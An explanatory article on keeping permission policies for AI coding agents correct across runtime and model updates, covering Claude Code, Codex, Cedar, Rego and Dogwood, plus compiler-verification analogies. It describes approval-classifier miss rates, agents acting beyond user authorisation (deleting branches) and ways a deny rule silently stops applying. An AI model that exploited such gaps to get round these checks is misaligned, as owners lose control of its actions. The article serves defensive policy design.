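# Keeping AI agent permission policies correct when runtimes and models change

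## Agents, permission rules and the parts that change

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act through tools, such as by editing files, running commands and fetching web pages. Someone who runs an agent normally writes a permission policy, which lists what the agent may do alone, what it must ask about first and what it may never do. The owner writes the policy once and leaves it unchanged, while the agent's makers release new versions of the software and introduce new models every few weeks. Either change can alter what the policy does in practice.

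This is easiest to observe in coding agents, which write and test software on a developer's machine, because much of their source code is public and their makers document the permission systems at length.

### From the model's text to an action

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the runtime (or "harness" in many sources), runs the model in a loop, offers it tools and applies permissions. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding runtimes, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They divide each into the same seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory, permissions, the coordination of several agents, and the interfaces for extensions.

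The loop can be very short. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system of roughly 100 lines, sends the model the conversation so far, runs the action in the reply as a command, and appends the output to the conversation. It repeats this until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit on steps or cost. Its only tool is a command shell, and by default it runs commands without asking anyone for approval. Claude Code has 43 tools, and much of its code is for deciding which tool calls to allow.

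A tool call is a request by the model to act. It consists of a tool's name and some inputs, such as the editing tool with a file path and the new text. The call is only text, and nothing happens on the machine unless the runtime lets it through. The enforcement point is the place in the software where the runtime allows or blocks the call. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code permits.

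### A small policy and its three decisions

Suppose a team lets a coding agent edit files in the project's top-level src directory and run the tests. The agent must ask before it pushes code, which means sending its changes to the shared copy that colleagues use. It may never read the secrets file, where the project keeps its passwords and access keys.

The three possible decisions on a tool call, from strictest to loosest, are deny, ask a person, and allow. Runtimes differ more in the names for these decisions than in the idea. Codex's rules use "forbidden", "prompt" and "allow", while Mistral's coding agent, Mistral Vibe, uses "never", "ask" and "always".

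The effect of an "ask" rule depends on whether somebody is there to answer. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode, a widely used open-source agent, rejects every such request when it runs unattended. Claude Code's don't-ask mode, which suits automated runs, also denies any action that would otherwise prompt the user. So the team's agent, which must ask before pushing during the day, cannot push at all in an overnight job under either setup.

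A runtime also needs a definition of which calls count as "running the tests", which owners supply as patterns. In Claude Code, a rule names a tool and, in parentheses, the uses it covers. `Bash(npm test *)` covers shell commands that begin with `npm test`, a common way to start a JavaScript project's tests, and `Edit(/src/**)` covers edits to anything below a src directory. A single character can change what a rule matches. `Bash(ls *)` matches the file-listing command `ls` with any options, and `Bash(ls*)`, without the space, also matches an unrelated program called `lsof`. The slash before `src` stands for a directory that depends on which settings file contains the rule, not for the root of the disk as it usually would. In the project's file, `/src/**` means the project's own src directory, but in a user's personal settings it means a folder inside Claude Code's configuration directory.

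### The path of one call

Suppose the model proposes to run the tests, and an allow rule covers that command. Anthropic lists the steps that follow for developers who build on Claude Code. The runtime first runs any hooks, which are programs the owner has attached to this point in the process. It then looks for a matching deny rule, and after that for a matching ask rule. If it finds neither, the session's permission mode, a general setting for how much to approve, may decide the call. Otherwise the runtime checks the allow rules, finds the one for the tests and starts the command. A call that is still undecided after these checks goes to a person, or to a program the developer has put in that person's place. After the command runs, its output is added to the conversation and the loop continues.

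This order doubles as the rule of precedence. Deny rules come before ask rules and ask rules before allow rules; the first match decides, and a more specific rule gets no priority. A broad deny rule for `aws`, the command-line tool for Amazon's cloud, blocks even a harmless listing command that has an allow rule of its own. (There is an exception. Where neither organisation-managed settings nor a company login applies, one type of installed extension, which Claude Code calls a mod, can approve a call that a deny rule refuses.)

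OpenCode resolves conflicts between rules differently from Claude Code. According to Barbaste and colleagues, it applies the last rule that matches. If a list begins with "ask before `git push`" and ends with "allow all `git` commands", Claude Code asks before a push, but OpenCode's method allows the push without asking.

Permission rules don't cover most of the calls an agent could make, so the default matters at least as much as the rules do. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the default depends on the tool. In Manual mode, reading files in the working directory needs no approval, but most shell commands, file edits and web requests need it. The default also depends on the mode, and Anthropic describes the modes on a separate page. The table covers a shell command that can change files, such as a build script, when no rule mentions it.

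| Runtime and setting | What happens to the unlisted command |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | A person decides |
| Claude Code, auto mode | A second model decides |
| Claude Code, don't-ask mode | The runtime denies it |
| Claude Code, bypass-permissions mode | It runs, with a few exceptions |
| OpenCode, established permission engine | It runs, if it stays inside the project |
| OpenCode, newer engine | The runtime denies it |

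Even the row that applies can change without the owner doing anything. Older versions of Claude Code start in Manual mode unless a setting specifies another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode from August 14. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan, except for organisations under Anthropic's configuration for health data. A team that had never chosen a mode kept all its rules, but a model replaced a person in deciding the calls that those rules leave open.

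### What rules, hooks, classifiers and sandboxes can stop

Permission rules apply before a tool runs and match the call as the model wrote it, so the same call under the same rules gets the same decision. But a shell rule matches the text of a command, and differently written commands can start the same program. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule is not a security boundary around the program.

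A hook can apply logic that a pattern cannot express, such as looking up a web address in a company list. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Code checks that the call is a shell command and then that it matches a pattern for deleting files before starting a short script that denies the call. In Claude Code, a hook's block overrides any allow rule, but its approval does not override a matching deny or ask rule. Like a rule, a hook of this type is applied before the call runs and cannot control what the command does afterwards.

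An approval classifier is a model that decides whether to allow tool calls, in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a call, and removes tool output because it might contain hostile instructions. A quick first pass flags doubtful calls, and a slower second pass reasons about those. A classifier can catch actions that no rule covers, such as an agent deleting branches on the shared server when asked to "clean up old branches".

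The classifier also makes mistakes. The version in that article blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff and let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. Fifty-two is a small sample, and the classifier has changed since. People may not do better. In a later Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their permission prompts. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, so the gap may not be the same size for a careful owner. It is still plausible that the classifier catches more than people do, given that Claude Code's users approve 97% of the prompts they get.

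A classifier is the wrong tool, though, for enforcing a rule that says "never". Anthropic lists reading a `.env` file, which often holds secrets, among the actions that auto mode allows by default, so only the deny rule in the team's policy blocks it. Claude Code applies deny rules and explicit ask rules before the classifier, so that deny rule stays in force when auto mode is on.

The test run is harder to contain because a test suite is a program, and it can open any file that the user's account can open. Claude Code applies a deny rule for reading to its built-in file tools and to the file commands it recognises in the shell, but not to a script that opens files itself. Stopping the script requires a sandbox, which is a set of operating system limits on what the agent's processes can read, write or reach. These limits apply to a command and every process it starts, whatever the command's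 text. But Anthropic's sandbox covers only shell commands, and the built-in reading tool, hooks and local tool servers run outside it. The team therefore needs both the rule and the sandbox to keep the secrets file closed. Claude Code adds its file rules to the sandbox's limits, so one deny rule can serve for both. However, the sandbox is off by default, and if it cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the owner has set Claude Code to quit instead.

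The sandbox is more central in Codex. OpenAI separates the sandbox mode, which determines what Codex can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must ask. Lecture slides from UT Austin make the same distinction. Under the `on-request` policy, Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go further. Tests that stay inside the sandbox need no rule, and OpenAI offers rules mainly for commands that have to run outside it. Codex's classifier is a separate agent that grades requests to leave the sandbox, which OpenAI calls Auto-review.

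### Declared, native and effective policy

The team's policy now exists in three forms. The declared policy is the permissions as their owner wrote them, independent of any one runtime. It can be the plain sentences about src, tests, pushing and secrets, or the same content in a policy language such as Cedar or Rego. The native policy is the declared policy translated into one runtime's settings format, such as Claude Code's `Edit` and `Bash` rules. The effective policy is the decisions the running system actually makes. It is not written in a file, so the team learns it by sending calls to the system and recording what happens.

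Reading the native policy doesn't show whether the effective policy still agrees with the declared one. For example, Claude Code accepts a rule such as `Write(docs/**)` without a warning but never matches file edits against it, because it checks file paths only against `Edit` and `Read` rules. The user therefore gets some unnecessary prompts if this is an allow rule, and no protection if it is a deny rule.

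Changes to several parts can make the effective policy differ from the declared one, even when the owner's text stays the same. A new version of the policy language can change the meaning of an existing sentence. The translator, whether a program or a person, can start producing different native rules from the same input. The runtime's matching code can also change. For example, an update that changes how many levels of subdirectories a pattern like `src/**` matches also changes which files the agent may edit.

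The set of tools also changes. Barbaste and colleagues report that between April and July 2026, Gemini CLI lost its tool for saving memories, and Codex was using one of two generations of tools for managing helper agents, depending on the model. A rule that names a removed tool matches nothing. Claude Code warns at startup about deny and ask rules for tools it doesn't recognize, but not about rules for tools that have been removed from Claude Code itself.

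The model can also change. Anthropic describes a deny or ask rule for a shell command as covering the form of the command that Claude usually produces. A successor may use a different form for the same action, which the rule may not cover. Where a classifier makes the permission decision, it is also a model with its own versions. Some changes arrive without an installed update. Codex, for example, fetches its instructions for each model from OpenAI's servers while it runs.

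Finally, Claude Code combines permission rules from the organisation's managed settings, the user's own file, the project's shared file, a local file and the command line. When a developer answers a prompt for a shell command with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a new allow rule in the local file, and that rule applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository. People also add rules by hand. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had themselves created an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

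## Policy languages whose meaning is written down

Claude Code and OpenCode can decide the same push differently under the same two rules, so a list of rules doesn't determine a decision until somebody also specifies how to interpret it. For a declared policy to mean the same thing across several runtimes, that interpretation has to be defined outside all of them. The designers of a policy language do this by defining which decision follows from any set of rules and any request.

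Programmers call this practice policy as code. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a small to-do list application. Without a policy language, the function that returns a list begins with four nested checks on who is asking. A programmer can easily misplace a "not" in these checks, an auditor has to read the application's code to find them, and adding a new kind of user requires edits in several places. With policy as code, one call to an authorization engine replaces the checks, and the rules move to files that people can review and compare separately from the application's code.

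The two most relevant languages of this kind are Cedar and Rego. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, developed Cedar and released it as open source. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine for many kinds of policies.

### How Cedar reaches a decision

A Cedar request has four parts: a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource (what the action applies to) and a context (a record of further facts). For an agent, the context can hold the inputs of the tool call. The application also sends data about the people and things involved, such as which groups a user belongs to.

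Each Cedar policy begins with `permit` or `forbid`, names the requests it covers, and may add conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` policy evaluates to true and no `forbid` policy does, and otherwise denies it. It therefore denies a request that no policy covers, a single matching `forbid` policy overrides any number of matching `permit` policies, and the order of the policies doesn't affect the result.

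The team's policy from the previous section could look like this in Cedar:

```
// The agent may read files.
permit (principal, action == Action::"readFile", resource);

// It may edit files under src.
permit (principal, action == Action::"editFile", resource)
when { context.path like "src/*" };

// It may run the tests.
permit (principal, action == Action::"runTests", resource);

// It may push code once a person has approved.
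permit (principal, action == Action::"pushCode", resource)
when { context.approved };

// It may never read the secrets file.
forbid (principal, action == Action::"readFile", resource)
when { context.path == ".env" };
```

The first rule is not in the team's original sentences. The team did not need it because Claude Code reads files in the working directory without asking. Cedar denies by default, so without that rule the agent could not open any file. Writing a policy in a language with a fixed meaning tends to expose such assumptions.

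The team chose the names `readFile`, `editFile` and so on, and no runtime uses exactly these, so software has to translate each runtime's tool calls into requests with these names. It also has to write each file path in one standard form, because Cedar compares paths as plain text. According to Cedar's security documentation, applications should normalize their inputs before requesting a decision.

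### Encoding "ask" in a language with two answers

Cedar returns only allow or deny, but the team needs a third decision for pushing code. The calling software can get it by using the `approved` field in the fourth rule and sending Cedar the same request twice, once with `approved` set to false and once with it set to true.

| Answer with `approved` false | Answer with `approved` true | Decision on the tool call |
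|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Deny | Allow | Ask a person |
| Deny | Deny | Deny |

A push gets a denial without approval and permission with it, so the software asks somebody. The rule on tests doesn't mention approval, so Cedar allows a test run both times and the agent proceeds alone. Reading `.env` fails both times, and no approval can change that. (The remaining combination, where approval takes a permission away, would be a mistake in the policy.)

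This works only if the value of `approved` comes from the software that asked the person, never from the model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* makes the same distinction in an example about shop discounts. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, but the order quantity comes from the model's tool call, so the policy needs to limit it.

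In Rego the problem doesn't arise, because a rule can return any value. Styra's *Rego Cheat Sheet*, from the company that created Open Policy Agent, has a rule that returns a request quota of 100 by default and 1,000 for internal users. A three-way decision takes the same form:

```
default decision := "deny"

decision := "ask" if input.action == "pushCode"
```

### When a runtime renames a field

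Suppose a runtime update renames the reading tool's input from `path` to `file_path`, but the policy stays the same. The software that builds the Cedar requests keeps the inputs' names, so the context now contains `file_path` instead of `path`.

The agent then tries to read `.env`. The first rule permits reading, and its condition still holds. The last rule looks up `context.path`, finds no such field and raises an error. According to Cedar's documentation, Cedar ignores any policy that raises an error, a behavior it calls "skip-on-error". This is the only error mode in Cedar's production source code, though according to a comment there, the developers debated others. With the prohibition skipped, one matching `permit` remains, and Cedar allows the read. Its response lists the policies that raised errors, but an application that checks only the decision will miss them.

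The same kind of rename in the editing tool has the opposite effect, because the failing rule is a `permit`. Cedar skips it and denies every edit. A developer will complain about that within minutes, but nobody complains when a prohibition stops applying, because the agent keeps working. A check fails closed if it denies when it cannot read, match or evaluate a rule. Because Cedar skips rules that produce errors, only its `permit` rules fail closed.

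One Cloud Please, a blog on cloud computing, works through a similar case, in which a `forbid` rule depends on a context field that may be absent. It suggests testing for the field inside the rule. For the secrets file, that gives:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"readFile", resource)
unless { context has path && context.path != ".env" };
```

Now the prohibition applies unless the request has a path and that path is something other than `.env`. After the rename, the agent can't read anything, which is inconvenient but safe. With `when { context has path && context.path == ".env" }` instead, the rule forbids nothing when the field is missing, and it no longer raises the error that might have alerted someone. The blog's other suggestion is for the application to turn an allow into a deny whenever the response reports an evaluation error. That covers every rule, but one faulty policy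 can then block requests unrelated to its purpose.

Rego has no error in this situation. A reference to a missing field is undefined, and so is a comparison that uses it. As Styra's *How to express OR in Rego* explains, a rule takes effect only if every expression in its body holds. Here is the team's key rule in Rego:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "readFile"
    input.path != ".env"
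}
```

If `path` is missing, the second line of the body is undefined, the rule doesn't take effect, and `allow` keeps its default of false. In an example from Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples*, a policy checks a field called `admin`, but the input contains a list called `roles` instead. The default makes the answer false. Without it, the answer would be undefined, and the calling program would have to decide how to handle that.

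A default doesn't protect every way of writing the rule, however. An author could equally define the secrets file separately:

```
allow if {
    input.action == "readFile"
    not secret_file
}

secret_file if input.path == ".env"
```

This version gives the same decisions as the other one for every request that has a path, so a reviewer comparing the two on ordinary requests would find no difference. When a request has no path, `secret_file` is undefined. Rego treats `not` before an undefined expression as true, so this version lets the agent read the file.

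### Catching the rename with a schema

Cedar's remedy is to find such faults before any request arrives. The owner supplies a schema, which declares the actions, the types of principal and resource that go with each, and the fields of the context. For the reading tool it might contain:

```
action readFile appliesTo {
    principal: Agent,
    resource: Project,
    context: { path: String }
};
```

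For each action in the schema, the validator determines which types of principal and resource can occur with it, then type-checks every policy for each combination. If the schema has `file_path` where the policy has `path`, the validator rejects the policy for an unrecognized attribute. It also rejects a policy that reads an optional field without first testing for its presence. The validator can determine that the condition in the weaker guard, the `when` version with `context has path`, is false for every possible request, and Cutler and colleagues designed it to warn about such policies.

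A validated policy is guaranteed to raise no type errors only on requests that conform to the schema. If the team keeps the old schema after the update, the policy passes validation but still fails in use, because the requests no longer conform. The schema therefore has to be based on the current tools. AWS generates it from the tool descriptions that servers publish under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Validation then catches a renamed input, provided somebody regenerates the schema and runs the validator after the update.

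### How AWS checked Cedar's engine

All of this assumes that the engine follows Cedar's definition. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers tested that assumption. They wrote Cedar twice. One version is a 1,673-line model in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state theorems and have a computer check the proofs. The other is the production engine, 15,693 lines of Rust built for speed and helpful error messages.

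The developers proved seven properties of the model. Four concern decisions: Cedar denies any request that satisfies a `forbid` policy, denies any request that satisfies no `permit` policy, allows only requests that satisfy at least one `permit` policy, and reaches the same decision regardless of policy order or duplicates. The fifth is that evaluating only the policies relevant to a request, which Cedar does for speed, never changes the decision. The last two are that validated policies raise no type errors and that Cedar's functions always finish.

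Nobody proved these properties for the Rust code. The developers check the code against the model with differential testing. A program generates millions of random policies, requests and sets of data, runs them through both the model and the code, and reports any disagreement. For parts without a model, such as the parser that reads policy text, they test general properties instead. For example, printing a policy and reading it back should produce the same policy. Each test ran for six hours a day.

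| Method | What it examined | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | The validator | 4 |
| Differential testing | Decisions of the Rust engine against the model | 6 |
| Differential testing | The Rust validator against the model | 4 |
| Property testing | Printing, formatting and rereading policies | 8 |
| Property testing | Type errors in validated policies | 3 |

One of the four bugs found through the proofs would have made the validator run forever on a certain kind of input. Random testing missed it because it was very unlikely to generate such an input. Testing also found faults that proofs about the model could not have found, because they were in code the model doesn't contain.

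Some of the disagreements came from errors in the model. For instance, it rejected a valid form of internet address that the Rust code accepted. In another case, neither version was plainly wrong. An early draft of Cedar had a function for the length of a string, and the two versions counted different units, since a character can take up several bytes. The developers concluded that the function would confuse users too, so they dropped it. If Cedar had been defined in prose, the ambiguity might have remained for years.

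Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that their random tests missed. The most worrying for permissions was a mistake in the production version of `in`, the operator that tests whether something belongs to a group. The tests had never generated an input that triggered it. Random testing depends heavily on what the generator produces. In one typical run, 35.5% of the generated conditions were just "true" or "false", which exercises very little. A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

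Until recently, developers could only measure such tendencies and adjust. In *Underpinning Property-Based Testing*, Ng, Mittelman and colleagues (2026) present a Lean library that lets developers prove them, for example by showing that a certain feature appears in the test data with at least some minimum probability. The paper describes a poor generator that can in theory produce any whole number, but it produces zero half the time and almost never exceeds 30, so it will miss any bug that needs a large number. Ng and colleagues used the library to derive generators for Cedar and to prove that the generators' output has properties Cedar's developers had wanted.

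The result is weaker than a proof of the running code, which researchers have achieved for some compilers. But it is much stronger than the public evidence about the matching code in the coding runtimes, and it directly addresses the question here of whether a given text and request lead to the defined decision.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

A defined meaning also lets a computer compare two policies over all possible requests. Suppose a colleague changes `"src/*"` to `"src*"` while tidying up the editing rule. Test requests reveal the difference only if somebody thought to include a file name that matches just one of the two patterns.

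Cedar's analysis translates each version of the policy into a logical formula in which the request and the surrounding data are unknowns, rather than trying out file names. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, then looks for a request that the new version allows and the old one denies. If no such request exists, the change allows nothing new. If one does, the analysis converts the solver's result back into an ordinary Cedar request, such as an edit to `src-old/config.js`. Swapping the two versions in the search finds requests that the change newly blocks.

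The two answers together give the four results in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*: the new version is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning each version allows something the other denies. In AWS's example, a developer splits one long rule for a photo-sharing site into three short ones, including a `forbid` for private photos. The new version looks the same but is less permissive, because owners can no longer open their own private photos. In AWS's article on agents, a change that looks like a restriction makes a discount rule more permissive. Someone adds a condition to the rule's exception, which narrows the exception and so broadens the permission. The old rule refused an order for 73 units of a limited-edition product, and the new one allows it.

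Cedar itself has only two decisions, but this analysis can also detect a change from "deny" to "ask" or from "ask" to "allow" as a loosening, provided it covers requests with both values of `approved`. A denied call is denied for both values, a call that needs a person is allowed only when `approved` is true, and a free call is allowed for both. Moving a call to a looser decision therefore turns at least one deny into an allow.

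An analysis like this is of little use if the translation into logic is wrong. Cutler and colleagues proved the translation correct on paper. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) gives proofs in Lean that cover the whole path, from the policies to the request the analysis returns. Assuming the solver is correct, the two versions are equivalent if the analysis finds no difference, and they differ on any request it returns. The proofs took almost 22,000 lines and about 500 hours of work, and they uncovered subtle bugs, including some in how the translation handles policies that raise errors. AWS runs a Rust version of the analysis in production and tests it daily against the Lean version. On eight sample applications, a typical query took less than a tenth of a second, and the analysis found likely mistakes in three of the applications.

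This precision is possible because Cedar has no general loops and its policies cannot read files or call a network. Cutler and colleagues write that no earlier authorization language has a translation into logic with the same guarantees. They compare Cedar with languages including Rego, which is older and can express more.

The analysis compares two policy texts under one schema. If a runtime renames an input and the policy doesn't change, there is only one text, so the analysis can't detect the problem. Detecting it requires the validator and an up-to-date schema.

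### Policy languages change too

A written definition applies to a particular version of a language. An older edition of Open Policy Agent's *policy language* guide has the rule `p { q["prod"] }`. In a later edition, the same rule is `p if q["prod"]`, and a rule that builds a set also needs the word `contains`. The two forms mean the same thing, but version 1.0 of Open Policy Agent requires the new words and by default does not load files in the old style.

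This change is fairly harmless because the engine reports an error immediately instead of silently making different decisions. But if the surrounding software starts without the policy it couldn't load, none of the prohibitions in the file apply, so the software should either refuse to start or deny every request.

Most changes to Cedar have been additions. Since Torlak's first version of the analysis, the language has gained dates and durations, labels on resources, and types with a fixed list of members. Even additions need care, as the written proposal for dates contained ambiguities that the developers had to resolve before they could put it into Lean. That work took 26 days, and extending the analysis and its proofs took another eight.

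### Rules about sequences of actions

Cedar evaluates one request at a time, and the same request with the same data always gets the same answer. But many rules people want for agents depend on what happened earlier. For example, a team might want to allow a push only if the tests have passed since the last edit, and Cedar cannot look that up.

In summer 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that adds such rules to Cedar. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and default deny and the priority of `forbid` stay the same. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the engine records the events of a session and checks conditions against that history on each request. With shortened names, the team's rule would be:

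```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pushCode", resource)
when temporal {
    !Action::"editFile"::request{ eventResource: resource }
    since within 1h
    Action::"runTests"::response{ eventResource: resource,
                                  output.passed: true }
};
```

It permits a push if a test run reported success within the past hour and the agent has requested no edit since. Other operators count events or add up amounts. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has rules for a maximum number of transfers in five minutes, a running total, and a single-use approval. The approval rules offer another way to encode "ask". A person's consent is a recorded event, and the policy itself can tie that consent to particular inputs and let it expire.

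The effect of these rules can depend on whether they use `request` or `response`. The engine records a request when it authorizes a call and a response when the call has succeeded. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* retells AWS's example of a $5,000 limit on transfers, in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive at the same moment. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because none has succeeded yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. A rule that imposes a pause after each transfer must use responses instead, because the current request would otherwise count as a recent transfer and block itself every time.

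Dogwood gives up some of what makes Cedar dependable. InfoQ reports that AWS made a separate language because Cedar's automated analysis doesn't support temporal conditions. Dogwood's decisions also depend on a record of events, which must be complete and trustworthy and use consistent names. If a runtime starts to log pushes under a new name, a `forbid` rule that limits the number of pushes won't count them. Each session has its own history, so limits reset in a new session, and AWS warns against relying on session history where the caller controls the session. Adding or updating a temporal policy ends open sessions because their history no longer matches the rules. AWS also limits time windows to 24 hours.

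### From English sentences to rules

Most people who know what an agent should be allowed to do don't write policies in Cedar. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that converts English rules into Cedar and applies them at a gateway between agents and their tools. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes extending the conversion to temporal rules.

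A language model drafts the policies. The validator then compares the draft with a schema generated from the tool descriptions, which catches invented tools and misspelled inputs. Next, Cedar's analysis looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or can never apply. AWS's examples include a refund rule that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once, when the author meant either one. Another rule covers orders of at least 100 units or fewer than 100, so it applies to every order. The service uses the findings to correct the draft. AWS writes that this loop significantly improves the accuracy of the policies but gives no figures. When someone attaches the policies to a gateway, the service examines the whole set for conflicts, such as a `forbid` that cancels a `permit` completely.

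These checks show that the rules refer to things that exist, raise no type errors on requests that conform to the schema, and are not absurd in a few recognizable ways. If an earlier version exists, the analysis can also determine exactly what changed. Fewer checks are available for temporal rules, though AWS lets owners run such a policy in a mode that only logs its decisions before they enforce it.

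None of the checks can compare the rules with what the author intended. If the model leaves out the team's sentence about the secrets file, the remaining four rules are still valid, consistent and free of errors. Default deny doesn't protect the file, because the first rule permits reading. A missing permission would be noticed as soon as the agent needed it, but a missing prohibition would not, so the author has to check that each original sentence has a rule.

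The author also has to decide what the words meant. "Files in src" could refer to the project's top-level `src` directory or to any directory of that name. A model might write `"src/*"` or `"*src/*"`, and both patterns pass every check. Few people would spot the difference by reading the rules. Cedar's analysis can compare the two drafts and return a request that one allows and the other denies, such as an edit to `docs/src/intro.md`. The team can then decide whether to let the agent make that edit.

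## What it means for a translated policy to be faithful

Cedar's analysis compares two policies in the same language, but the team's coding agent doesn't read Cedar. Somebody has to translate the declared policy into the runtime's own settings, and the two forms differ in their action names, their patterns and sometimes the decisions they offer. To judge the translation, the team needs to define what a translation must preserve.

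Compiler researchers have worked on definitions of faithful translation for more than half a century. A compiler translates the code people write into processor instructions, and a mistake in the translation can make the compiled program violate properties the programmers established for the original.

### What CompCert's theorem guarantees

CompCert is a compiler for a large subset of C. Its developer proved it correct with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009), a program's observable behavior includes a record of its inputs and outputs, and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong" by attempting an undefined operation, such as reading beyond the end of an array. Semantic preservation means that compilation does not change this behavior.

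The strictest version would require the source program and the compiled program to have exactly the same possible behaviors. Leroy considers that too strong to be usable. C leaves the order of some calculations open, so one source program can have several permitted behaviors, and a compiler normally settles on one of them. A compiler may also drop a division by zero whose result nobody uses, after which the program no longer goes wrong. The usable version runs in one direction only:

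```
If the source program S cannot go wrong,
then every behavior of the compiled program C is also a behavior of S.
```

This relation is a form of refinement, meaning the compiled program may have fewer possible behaviors than the source program but no new ones.

Refinement preserves any property that holds for every behavior of the source program. Suppose engineers prove from the source code that a pumping station's control program never opens a certain valve while the pump is running. Every behavior of the compiled program is also a behavior of the source program, so the proof covers both, and the engineers don't have to repeat it for the machine code. A statement that something *can* happen might not carry over, because the compiler may have removed the only behavior in which it does.

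A verified compiler may also report an error instead of producing code, so a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified, "although useless", as Leroy puts it. He relies on ordinary testing to show that CompCert accepts the programs people need.

The theorem relates two mathematical descriptions, one of the C subset and one of the PowerPC processor's instructions. Anyone relying on it has to trust that these descriptions match the language standard and the real processor. They also have to trust the parser, assembler and linker, which Leroy had not verified, as well as Coq and the tools that turn the Coq text into a running compiler. He considers the descriptions perhaps the most delicate of these, and suggests testing them and having experts review them.

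The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, of which 14% define the compiler's algorithms and 76% are the correctness proof. On a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran 12% slower on average than those from GCC, a widely used open-source compiler, at its second optimization level. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) describes CompCert as mature enough for industry and appealing for aircraft software, but unattractive to developers of less critical systems because it optimizes only moderately.

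### Where the bugs were when researchers went looking

A large test of C compilers gives some idea of what the proof achieved. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues used Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Each program prints a number computed from the final values of its variables. If one compiler's version prints a different number from the others, that compiler is probably wrong, so the test doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance.

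The comparison works only if the C standard gives each generated program a single meaning. The standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior and 52 kinds of unspecified behavior. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from generating varied programs whose results don't depend on any of them.

Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 compiler teams. They found 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another major open-source compiler. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, shipped with Ubuntu Linux, compiled a short function so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

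CompCert's few bugs were outside the part that had been proved correct. Six were in the unverified front end, which reads C and simplifies it. Two more came from the description of the PowerPC processor, which lacked a limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. As a result, CompCert produced instructions with numbers that were too large, which the assembler caught. The researchers also found a handful of crashes. They found no bugs in the optimizing stages, where every other compiler they tested had some. About six CPU-years of testing turned up no wrong code from the version of CompCert then under development.

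If policy translation is similar, then after the translator's main logic is proved correct, any remaining faults would likely be in the code that reads the policy or in the translator's assumptions about the runtime.

### Checking each translation instead of the translator

Proving a compiler correct tends to freeze its design, because every change, even a minor revision, means redoing the proof. In *Translation Validation*, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998) proposed checking each output against its input instead of proving the compiler correct. If an analyzer can establish that the output correctly implements the input, it produces a proof, which a second, much simpler program checks. Otherwise, it produces a counterexample, a scenario in which the two programs behave differently.

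Their test case was a translation from SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C. A SIGNAL program computes all its values for a step at once. The C program computes them line by line, so partway through a step its variables don't correspond to anything in the SIGNAL program. The definition of a correct translation therefore includes a mapping from states of the C program to what an observer of the SIGNAL program would see. In their example, the two programs correspond at one designated line in each cycle, and the comparison ignores all states in between.

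Leroy points out that an unproved compiler combined with a proved validator gives as strong a guarantee as a proved compiler, since output is accepted only if it passes the check. CompCert uses this method to assign a program's variables to the processor's registers. A good assignment is hard to find but easy to check, so an unproved heuristic proposes one. A proved checker then tests three simple conditions, for instance that two variables needed at the same time never share a register. If any condition fails, compilation stops.

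Alive2 applies translation validation to LLVM, whose roughly 2.6 million lines of C++ are too many to prove correct. It translates the original and optimized versions of a function into logic (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021, *Alive2*). A solver then searches for an input on which the optimized version shows a behavior that the original could not, much as Cedar's analysis searches for a request that distinguishes two policies. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that they check refinement rather than equivalence because compilers often change the meaning of code in permitted ways.

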